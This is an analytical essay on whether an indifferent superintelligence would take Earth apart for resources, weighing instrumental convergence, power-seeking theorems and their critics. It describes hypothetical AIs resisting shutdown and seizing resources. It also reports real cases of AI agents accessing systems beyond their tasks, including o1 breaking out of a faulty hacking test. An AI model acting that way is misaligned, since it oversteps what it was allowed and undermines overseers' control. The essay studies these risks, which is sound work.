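# Would a superintelligence take Earth apart for its resources, or leave it intact?

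## The claim and its parts

Some AI risk researchers claim that a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, would use up the Earth if it placed no value on the planet or anyone on it. It would take the planet's matter, energy or sunlight because they are useful, without needing to hate people, and whatever lived there would die as a side effect. Critics reply that Earth holds a very small share of the solar system's resources, and that even a weak reason to leave it alone might be enough.

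The best-known wording comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but "you are made out of atoms ...". The sentence is from his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Yudkowsky had announced a draft to several mailing lists on 4 June 2006. Many people quote a slightly different version, in which the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", and some copies of the chapter also have that wording.

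In the chapter, the sentence ends a passage about speed. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks far faster than people and has acquired molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. He argues that such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and that people would survive only if the AI considered what would happen to them when choosing the new arrangement.

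His claim that an AI can use your atoms leaves open whether it would. An AI would also gain little from the atoms in human bodies. At 60 kilograms each, 8.3 billion people weigh about 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of Earth's mass. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* makes the stronger argument that people need scarce resources to survive and AIs may have other uses for those resources. An AI that harnessed all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy could kill everyone without touching their bodies.

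A few pages before his sentence about atoms, Yudkowsky also warned against what he calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, which is inferring what an AI would be motivated to do from what it could do. The sentence about atoms covers only what an AI could do, so a separate argument is needed for motive. Much of that argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Andy Fitch's interview with Bostrom, *Letter from Utopia*, starts from this definition, which doesn't include wisdom or kindness. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. Planning and engineering are the parts of that skill that matter most to what happens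 to Earth.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to another goal. An AI with the final goal of making paperclips might want iron ore and electricity, but only to make paperclips. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, including acquiring resources.

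Bostrom pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. His examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. He allows for exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to have complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

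Bostrom answers the natural objection that a superintelligence would work out what is right and then do it. He can draw on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire, but his thesis doesn't depend on it. It is enough that an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs recommend. He also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, since the man could still be superb at planning. Likewise, even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an AI might be a brilliant engineer and lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

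All of this concerns what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice, though he thinks a goal such as calculating pi would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over a separate question, which is what goals real training would produce. The possibility itself is less contested. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which step of the case he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the statement too full of jargon to judge.

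An indifferent AI is one whose goals give no positive or negative weight to humans or to life on Earth. Misaligned AI is a broader category that includes any AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. A misaligned AI may be indifferent, or it may still care about people a little.

### How the claim developed

The idea that an advanced intelligence would take planets apart predates the worry about AI. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson published *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, which suggested that astronomers look for alien civilisations by the heat they give off. He reasoned that matter and energy limit any technical civilisation's growth, and that in a solar system like ours those limits are roughly the mass of Jupiter and the sun's entire output. Industry growing at 1 percent a year would expand a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter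 apart and rearranging it would use as much energy as the sun gives out in 800 years. Spread around the sun at twice Earth's distance, the material would make a habitable shell two or three metres thick. Later writers usually picture a Dyson swarm instead, a vast number of separate collectors in orbit that catch much or all of a star's light.

Dyson said he was describing what might have happened in other systems, not predicting what would happen in ours. He later called the whole idea "a little joke", as Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022) recounts. His arithmetic does not depend on how seriously he took the idea. But the builders he described are a living species whose population strains its supplies, and they take a planet apart to have somewhere to live. An AI with no population to house needs some other reason to do so.

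Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gives an example. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. It takes the matter for computation rather than living space, because more computation would serve its goal and it has no other goal to hold it back. The material it would be making is called computronium, which Bostrom explained in a 2014 online question session, *Science AMA series*, as matter in the best possible arrangement for computing.

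Yudkowsky's chapter followed, and in 2014 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider readership. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, set out the book's reasoning as separate premises. One is orthogonality, and another is that a superintelligence would have the means to take control of any resource on Earth, including humans. The philosopher John Danaher explained on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) that Bostrom was asking whether a superintelligent AI would be likely to create an existential risk, a category that includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as its extinction. Such a catastrophe could leave the planet whole and some people alive, so Bostrom's conclusion is not quite that Earth would be gone.

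In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In their illustrative story, an AI invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and launches probes into space. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what would happen in the years before one exists. These objections concern the AI's goals and power, and Kraus does not dispute that Earth would be worth taking.

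### Five premises

The claim that an indifferent superintelligence would use up the Earth rests on five premises.

1. The AI gives no weight to Earth or to anything that lives there.
2. More resources always serve its goals, so that it never has enough.
3. Earth, or the sunlight that reaches it, is worth the trouble of taking.
4. The AI is able to take it.
5. Nothing outside the AI makes sparing Earth pay.

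They fit together as a sum. Let V be what Earth's matter, energy or sunlight would add to the AI's goals, and C what it would cost to take. Let W be the weight the AI itself gives to leaving Earth alone, and P whatever it stands to gain from others by doing so, or to lose by not doing so. With everything measured in terms of the AI's own goals, an AI that is able to take Earth does so when

V − C > W + P.

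Indifference sets W to zero, and the last premise sets P to zero. The claim then requires only that V exceed C, even slightly, meaning that Earth yields more than collecting it uses up. The availability of Jupiter and the asteroids doesn't refute this, because an AI that can take both them and Earth doesn't need to choose. If the AI's machinery is limited, it may take larger or easier targets first, but that would only delay its taking Earth.

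If all five premises hold, the AI takes Earth's matter, the sunlight that reaches it, or both. People and other living things die either way, unless they have moved somewhere the AI leaves alone. The AI takes the planet apart only if it wants the matter. If it wants only the light, Earth stays intact but becomes dark and frozen.

How much danger remains depends on which premise fails. If the AI cares about people slightly, W is above zero, and the dispute becomes whether W is greater than V − C. Even a very small W is enough if V − C is smaller still. In *Its Favorite Things*, the online supplement to their fifth chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount.

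If the AI has enough resources without Earth, or Earth is not worth the effort of dismantling, the planet stays intact, but humans could still be driven extinct. Bostrom argues that, apart from any need for raw materials, the AI would in many situations have reason to remove threats to itself and its goals. People could be such a threat because, having just built one superintelligence, they might build a second.

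An AI's lack of ability protects Earth less than it may seem to. Kraus is right that intelligence is not the same as power. Self-replicating factories may be very hard to invent, and billions of humans, perhaps with billions of other capable AI agents, could stand in the way. But an AI that keeps its goals and keeps gaining power will face the same calculation again later, with a lower C. Rivals also affect how much an AI would want to acquire. Bostrom's strongest claims about limitless acquisition apply to a superintelligence with no serious opposition, and he concedes that the strategic situation of an AI unsure whether it has rivals is not well understood.

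Outside incentives could save Earth even if every other premise is true, but only while those incentives last. Bostrom describes an AI that wants only digits of pi and behaves well because good behaviour currently gets it more digits. It stops behaving well as soon as it expects to get more digits by destroying the human species. P would protect Earth permanently only if it stayed large even after the AI had become far stronger than everyone it dealt with.

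### Four things that could survive

"Earth survives" can mean that the planet remains as a body of rock and metal in its orbit, that the living things on it survive, or that the people alive today do. It can also mean the survival of uploads, which are working digital copies of people's brains, or of records, such as a stored brain scan or genome that nobody is running. Any of these could last without the others.

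An AI that cared slightly about living people and about nothing else on Earth might move thousands of them into a sealed underground shelter with its own power, air and crops, then let its industry heat the surface until nothing could live there. The planet would still be in its orbit and the human species would still exist, but the forests, the ocean life and everyone who didn't fit in the shelter would be gone. If the same AI cared only about information, it might scan every brain, store the scans and take the planet apart, leaving only records. Dyson's civilisation takes a planet apart and lives on in what it builds from the pieces. The conclusion of Yudkowsky's chapter includes the reverse case, a dead planet still orbiting its star.

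An AI can therefore keep people alive without sparing Earth, where sparing Earth means leaving it whole, lit and habitable. Sparing Earth would require the AI to give up more, possibly much more, because a shelter needs only a small fraction of the sunlight that a living planet does. Both V and W in the sum above depend on what the AI would be preserving, so it might well maintain a shelter but not spare the planet.

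People could also survive and still live terribly. The blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewing the 2025 book, retells Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users chatting. Once superintelligent, Mink puts people in cages and makes them talk to it day and night and express delight. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a toy example, far too simple to be a forecast. When they add one small complication, Mink prefers synthetic partners and kills everyone. In the first version, the people and the planet survive, but only because Mink has a use for its captives.

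## Why more resources serve almost any goal

An indifferent AI has no reason to spare Earth, but it also needs a reason to take it. The usual reason given is that matter and energy help with almost any goal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, consumes the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. The example is much like Bostrom's story of the giant calculating device.

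### The argument in words

Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies they will have unless someone deliberately counteracts them. One of these is to acquire resources. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he applied the argument to a robot that only plays chess. He said that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

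Omohundro considers any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. He argues that if such an AI can rewrite itself, it will look for flaws in its own decision-making, because they can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, burning fuel without ending up better off by his own standards. According to a theorem in economics, an agent is safe from all such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising expected utility, which means scoring every outcome, weighting each score by the outcome's probability, and choosing the action with the highest total. Omohundro therefore expects a self-improving AI to turn itself into an expected-utility maximiser.

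With more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), an agent can do more of almost anything. A maximiser whose goal has nothing to do with other people has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting these resources.

Bostrom accepts the conclusion about resources but doubts part of the argument for it. An agent that never expects to meet anyone out to exploit it, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being slightly inconsistent, so it has no strong reason to remove every inconsistency. He also thinks the word "drive" is misleading. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

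In his own argument, Bostrom weighs the benefits of acquiring more resources against the drawbacks. People mostly gather wealth beyond their basic needs for comfort and status, but he calls it entirely unwarranted to assume that a superintelligence with no need for status would stop at a modest amount, perhaps enough to run its mind and a virtual world. A resource's value depends on what the available technology can make of it, and with mature technology an AI could turn raw matter and energy into whatever its goal requires. It could run itself faster or for longer, create more lives, or build backups and defences. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

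Once an AI can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from materials it finds, one successful launch is enough to colonise much of the observable universe. Expansion then takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even if each extra star system adds very little. Bostrom argues that even an AI that cares only about what happens in one small volume of space, such as its home planet, would harvest the rest of the cosmos to compute better ways of using that volume and to defend it.

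Impatience would not stop an AI from gathering more resources either. Suppose an AI values anything that happens a century later half as much. The resources brought in by a probe launched in a million years would be worth almost nothing to it today, but so would the resources used for the launch. The million-year wait shrinks both values by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is larger.

Bostrom says an AI may do better by using the resources it already has if it lacks efficient ways to collect more or turn them into something useful. This is the main exception he names, apart from the case where rivals already own everything within reach.

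It might be possible to predict that an AI would seek resources without being able to predict its methods. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use chess to make this point, in reply to the objection that no one can predict what something so much cleverer than people would do. A weak player can't guess the next move of a very strong program, but he can be confident that the program will win.

### A world divided into regions

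The argument so far is only that resources are useful, and a planet could be useful but still not worth taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to find out when an agent would strip the resources from a region it does not care about.

The model's world consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The action changes the region's state and may use up, return or produce resources. Resources can include technology, so some actions are possible only once the agent has the right machines, and the agent may have to spend resources on travel before it can act in distant regions. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score. Regions affect each other only through the agent's shared stock of resources.

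An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it leaves the agent with everything it put into a region, plus something new. An example is building solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. They prove that every optimal plan takes something from a region if four conditions hold.

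1. The agent is indifferent to the region.
2. The region offers a cheap lunch.
3. The agent can collect it without using resources that its plans elsewhere need.
4. What it collects makes possible a better result elsewhere than it could get without that region.

If the fourth condition fails, a weaker result still holds. As long as the cheap lunch is compatible with some optimal plan, taking it doesn't set back the agent's goal, so at least one optimal plan includes taking something from the region. In another version of the result, an agent that cares about the region, but only up to some limit, still takes something from it if the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit. This is almost the inequality V − C > W + P from the previous section, without P, the outside incentives.

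The "something" in the theorem could be very little. A superintelligence that took one truckload of gravel from Earth and never came back would satisfy the theorem. To conclude anything close to the destruction of Earth, Benson-Tilsen and Soares need a more specific example, the Bit Universe.

In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of cells, and all the rows are the same length. Each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for used-up matter. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible at the end, and it may value 1s in some regions more than in others.

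A simple example has two regions of ten cells each. "Earth" has four 1s and six 0s, arranged in a way that suits the people living there. "Space" has ten 0s. The AI starts with no energy. It gets one point for each 1 in Space and no points for anything on Earth.

If the AI leaves Earth alone, it has to get its energy by burning cells in Space. Its best option is then to burn five of them and change the other five into 1s, for a score of 5. If it burns Earth instead, it gets ten units of energy, changes all ten cells in Space into 1s and scores 10, twice as much. To score 10, it has to burn every cell on Earth, including the four that were already 1s.

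The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the other regions together hold at least as many 0s as one region has cells, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of the cells in the region the agent doesn't care about.

Now suppose the AI does give some value to the 1s on Earth. The best plan then depends on how much.

| Value of a 1 on Earth | What the AI burns | Earth at the end |
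|---|---|---|
| Less than half a point | All ten cells on Earth | Ten Xs |
| Between half a point and one point | Earth's six 0s and two cells in Space | Four 1s and six Xs |
| More than one point | Eight cells in Space | Ten 1s |

In every row, the inhabitants lose the arrangement they had. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion from their own version of the model. They argue that an AI that cares about a region will rebuild it to suit itself, and that the result is unlikely to match human preferences. But this conclusion depends heavily on the goal they chose. An agent that can only count 1s cannot value the way Earth's inhabitants have arranged it. If the AI instead got one point for each Earth cell that stayed as it was, it could leave the whole region alone. The toy model is therefore much better evidence about indifferent AIs than about ones that care a little.

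The argument would fail if reaching and burning an Earth cell used up a full unit of energy, because the AI would then gain nothing and Earth would stay as it was. So Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that anyone who expects an indifferent AI to ignore people has to argue that stripping Earth would use more resources than it yields. They find this implausible for a planet with so much sunlight and living matter.

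The model assumes a heavily idealised agent that knows how the world works, always finds the best plan and stands outside the regions it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their results may have little bearing on which plans a limited algorithm would find. But they think that if a perfect maximiser would find a way to strip a region of its resources, a powerful AI that only roughly maximises would probably do so too, provided it could work out how.

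### What "most goals" means

Using the Bit Universe model means first choosing the AI's goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead fixes the environment and examines what an ideal agent would do across all the goals it might have.

They worked with Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and reward. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, and each action leads to a next state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximizes total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 1, the agent is very patient.

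Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, over a whole range of things it might want:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The formula averages over reward functions.

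Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can choose between two states to settle in, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With three states to choose from, it is 3/4. Power in this sense roughly means having options, and an agent can have it without ruling over anyone or owning any matter.

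The main argument is about symmetry. Suppose a patient agent can go left, to a single state it can never leave, or right, to three states, any of which it can settle in. Four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Going right is best in 18 of them, because the left state gets the highest reward in only 6.

The same conclusion follows without counting. If left is best in a deal, swapping the left state's reward with that of one state on the right makes right best. Each deal that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so deals favouring left cannot be the majority. Turner and colleagues extend this idea in their proofs to environments where the options to the right contain a copy of the options to the left.

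"Most reward functions" means most of the different ways of assigning one set of rewards, with each way counted once. It doesn't mean that engineers would probably build an AI with such a goal. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some of these ways may well be more likely than others.

Their results imply that an agent maximising its average reward will avoid shutdown under most reward functions if shutdown is a state it can't leave. The same holds for dying in Pac-Man, even though most of the reward functions counted are unlike the game's real score.

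However, more power isn't always the better choice. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions. If an agent already knows which state it wants to reach, going to the more powerful state first can delay it.

None of this shows that an AI would take planets apart, since it can stay switched on and keep its options open without doing so. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else. The conjecture is reasonable, since an AI with more matter and energy can usually bring about more outcomes. But taking a living planet apart would also remove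 some of the AI's options, including keeping that planet alive.

Turner and colleagues expect that optimal agents would tend not to break a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves them fewer options. A living Earth is similar, since an AI could take it apart later but might find it very hard to put back together. This gives an AI a reason to wait if it is unsure what it will want. The reason is much weaker for an indifferent AI that knows its goal, because it gains nothing from keeping an option it will never use.

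Real AIs aren't optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the results to any decision-maker that someone could redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting. These include anything that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes, even if its choices are not the best possible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the same extension and predicts that trained AIs will tend to seek power under most settings of the reward function, insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. That is a big condition, since an AI may come out of training pursuing something else.

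### Objections to the theorems

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) points out that neither set of theorems proves the claim people want it to support, which is that a wide range of AIs would pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He also argues that Bostrom's thesis moves too quickly from saying that something would help an agent to concluding that the agent would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

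Thorstad objects to the premise that an AI would be indifferent to people. An AI that gave no weight to people would have nothing that works like his own scruples, and he finds it plausible, though not at all new, that such an AI would treat humanity badly. He compares this to how he treats coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds to powder every morning.

He denies that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give any reason to expect an indifferent AI. In their model somebody sets the weight on the human region, and he thinks designers would naturally set it high. He also suggests that an AI could estimate how likely people are to judge an action acceptable and rule out anything that scores too low. If either idea worked, the AI would no longer be indifferent. Kraus called it unsettled whether developers can train an AI to have such a weight or follow such a rule, and that question can't be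 resolved with the regional model.

Thorstad also objects that an agent wise enough to defeat humanity would not be as foolish as the simple reinforcement learner the theorems describe. He points out that existing AIs can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so a superintelligence would presumably understand that wiping people out is wrong. It probably would, but Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that understands this and is not motivated by it. Thorstad grants that someone could argue for such an AI, and says only that they have to make the argument.

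His criticism of the counting is stronger. A person might help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we reassign the moral values of these four acts at random, most of the reassignments will favor some other act over helping, but we can't infer from this what a fairly decent person would do.

Thorstad then replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do things like count sheep but from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of all the agent's other options, and by the same theorems, going there is now the better choice under most reward functions. Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but then developers would have an easy safety measure. Or they could reply that a sophisticated AI would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and would not be tempted. Thorstad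 has some sympathy for that reply, but it relies on what the AI values instead of on counting states.

I think he is right that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world.

The online article *Instrumental convergence* suggests counting differently, by asking what the best plans for most goals with short descriptions have in common. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is a short description, and an AI with that goal would have no preference between one sheep-counting state and another. It would therefore have no reason to seek out Dreamland, but it would have reason to seek more iron and electricity. The argument for resources then survives, but its defenders have to assume that real AIs will have goals of this kind, about quantities of things in the outside world.

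In a draft of his paper *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow questions whether acquiring resources is a common means to different goals. He considers an AI with random desires and finds that it would tend to preserve those desires, keep more choices open for later and leave less to chance. But he finds no general tendency to acquire resources, and would not give better than even odds that the AI's choices promote acquiring them.

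This result may partly reflect the kind of choice Gallow considers. Resources are useful for later choices, so an AI that makes a single choice and then stops has no use for them. When the AI also faces later choices, Gallow finds that it leans towards having more of them, and choices depend largely on matter and energy. Thorstad reports a further argument of Gallow's, that disempowering humans might close off options because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. That would matter to an AI whose goal involves dealing with people, but an AI that wants digits of pi wouldn't need anyone to interact with.

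Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he warns that the claim may not help much with prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. A fleet of space probes is more useful for some goals and a government's trust for others, so unless the goal is specified, there may be no fact about which gives more power. This problem shrinks as an AI comes closer to controlling everything, since it could then have both. An AI able to take Earth apart would be close to that point, so the problem applies less to it than to the AIs that come before it.

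Endless expansion also seems to require an AI that keeps the same goal, and Omohundro and Bostrom both argue that a rational AI would protect its goals from change. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) replies that an AI that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that one. Omohundro and Bostrom look at the moment before the change, when the AI still has the goal and can foresee that a later self without it would do less to achieve it. An AI that chooses by predicted results would therefore protect the goal, whether or not rationality requires it to. The dispute matters less for Earth than for the wider universe, because the goal would only have to last long enough for the AI to take one planet, and the same matter might serve a new goal just as well.

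### Evidence from AI agents

In 2026, AI agents working on limited tasks gained access to computer systems that were not part of those tasks. Omohundro predicted this kind of behaviour for his chess robot, though on a much larger scale. Access was useful for the agents' tasks, so they did not need a final goal of breaking into systems to seek it, and their developers' restrictions did not stop them.

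The incidents make it harder to dismiss instrumental convergence as a product of imagining machines as ambitious people, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI would take apart a planet. The agents obtained access and information, which are easy to copy and had some use in their tasks. An agent that wants just enough access to finish a job would behave the same way at this stage as one that would go on collecting resources forever. To tell them apart, we would have to see what an agent does when it has finished its task and could freely take more resources. Training could also have taught the agents a habit of pushing past obstacles, without any plan that extends beyond the task, and that habit might never lead them to seek more matter.

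## Whether an AI could ever have enough

An AI that finds resources useful might still reach a point where it wants no more of them. Whether it does depends on its goal and on how much each additional planet's worth of matter and energy would help achieve that goal.

### Four kinds of goal

Some goals are achieved in proportion to the resources available. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can make twice as many with twice as much iron and electricity, and it values each additional paperclip as much as the first.

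Other goals have diminishing returns, meaning each addition is worth something, but less than the one before. If an AI valued the logarithm of its resources, going from one planet to two would be worth as much to it as going from a thousand to two thousand.

A goal can also have a ceiling, a level of success beyond which nothing more counts. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk based mostly on Carl Shulman's work, Salamon considered AIs that want copies of some genome, up to a maximum of n. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough, and the AI would rather have that for certain than a 10 percent chance of everything. If it takes the whole universe to reach n, the AI prefers the gamble. If n is larger still, the AI might put everything into physics experiments, hoping for some very unlikely route to vastly more resources, so a ceiling that high does not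 protect Earth.

A "good enough" goal is a rule for choosing, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The agent looks for an option that passes some threshold and takes it, even if better ones exist.

Diminishing returns protect Earth less than they seem to. An AI that is certain it can take Earth and end up with more usable energy than it started with gains by doing so, even if each extra unit of energy is worth less to it than the last. But if the AI has to gamble, diminishing returns may lead it to refuse to risk what it has for a chance at much more.

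This is how the four compare for an indifferent AI, if Earth yields more than it costs to take.

| Goal | If success is certain | If failure would cost the AI what it has |
|---|---|---|
| Value in proportion to resources | Takes Earth | Takes Earth if the average result is a gain |
| Diminishing returns | Takes Earth | Needs better odds |
| Ceiling, already reached | Takes Earth only to make its success more secure | Usually leaves Earth alone |
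| Good enough | May or may not take Earth | May or may not take Earth |

An AI may also care less about the future than the present, but this prevents expansion only when the risks come much sooner than the benefits. *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* describes an AI that wants a tungsten cube to stay on a certain desk and discounts the future at 21 percent a year. Half the value it can ever get comes in the first three years, and only about a thousandth comes after the first thirty. The AI would not accept a 1 percent risk of losing the cube today to get Earth's matter if that matter would take thirty years to start helping protect the cube. It might accept that risk if it could seize everything within a week.

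Salamon mentions an extreme version, an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape. But the AI might tamper with the clock it uses to measure time. If its built-in notion of time were more robust, it might devote itself to inventing a time machine to return to the moments it values most.

### Thirty-two paperclips

An AI that wants only a fixed number of things may still keep acquiring resources after it has them. Bostrom considers an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can check repeatedly that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but the AI will keep checking, and acquiring resources to check with, if checking has no relevant downside and nothing else would serve the goal better. Bostrom calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion", according to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading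 group's discussion of part of his 2014 book.

Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI and failure 0. Suppose also that after all the checking it can do with one factory, the AI still sees a one-in-a-trillion chance that something is wrong with the paperclips. If turning Earth into instruments and computers would remove nine tenths of that doubt, the gain would be 9 × 10⁻¹³. The AI would take Earth even for that gain if it had no other use for the planet and lost nothing it cared about by taking it.

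If the AI's goal also included a penalty of 10⁻³⁶ for each kilogram of matter it moves, the penalty for making 32 paperclips would be negligible. But Earth's mass is 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so the penalty for taking it apart would be 6 × 10⁻¹², nearly seven times what the AI would gain, and it would leave the planet alone. A one-in-a-billion risk that taking Earth apart would ruin the paperclips would also be enough to deter it, since the expected loss would be about a thousand times the gain.

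A discount rate can also stop the AI if starting the project involves an immediate loss. Suppose there is no penalty for moving matter, but launching the project means a loss of 10⁻¹⁴ today, and the extra certainty arrives in thirty years. An AI that doesn't discount the future gains ninety times what it loses. If the AI values that certainty half as much for every three years it has to wait, the gain shrinks to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, less than a tenth of the loss, and the AI doesn't begin. If the loss also came in thirty years, the AI would go ahead.

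These limits protect the planet better than they protect people. If the AI saw a one-in-a-million chance that someone would melt its paperclips down for scrap, killing everyone would be worth about a million times more to it than the planet-sized inspection. It could probably do this while moving very little matter, so the penalty would not stop it.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The commenter argues that if the AI can't understand that instruction, there is no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips". This is a fair point about understanding, but training an AI to comply is harder, because a developer can count ten paperclips but can't check every way an AI might disturb the world.

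### Why one ambitious AI might be enough

Yudkowsky argues that even if some AIs would stop acquiring resources, others would not, and that one such AI is enough to doom Earth. His essay, which MIRI republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, gives one argument about developers and two that are more technical.

He argues that developers will replace AIs that lack ambition. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or a startup would continue. He adds that training on ever harder problems produces AIs that don't give up. In a test of its hacking skills, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a way to control the machine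 running the test, and started a new copy of the program with a command that made it print the secret text o1 was meant to find.

An AI doesn't need human passions to be this persistent. *Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that stories of AI takeover project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yudkowsky's example of the chess program Stockfish is a good reply, since Stockfish has no passions and still contests every pawn.

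But Stockfish also stops at checkmate. It plays relentlessly within a game and pursues nothing outside it. Companies have good commercial reasons to want AIs that work relentlessly on customers' problems, and equally good reasons to avoid AIs that collect resources for themselves. So Yudkowsky is probably right that lazy AIs won't succeed in the market, but an AI can work hard without being insatiable.

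He argues more convincingly that modest behaviour proves little. When people mention a clever friend who has no wish to rule the universe, he replies that nobody has ever offered that friend the chance. Similarly, the behaviour of an AI that has only ever handled small sums is weak evidence of what it would do with large ones.

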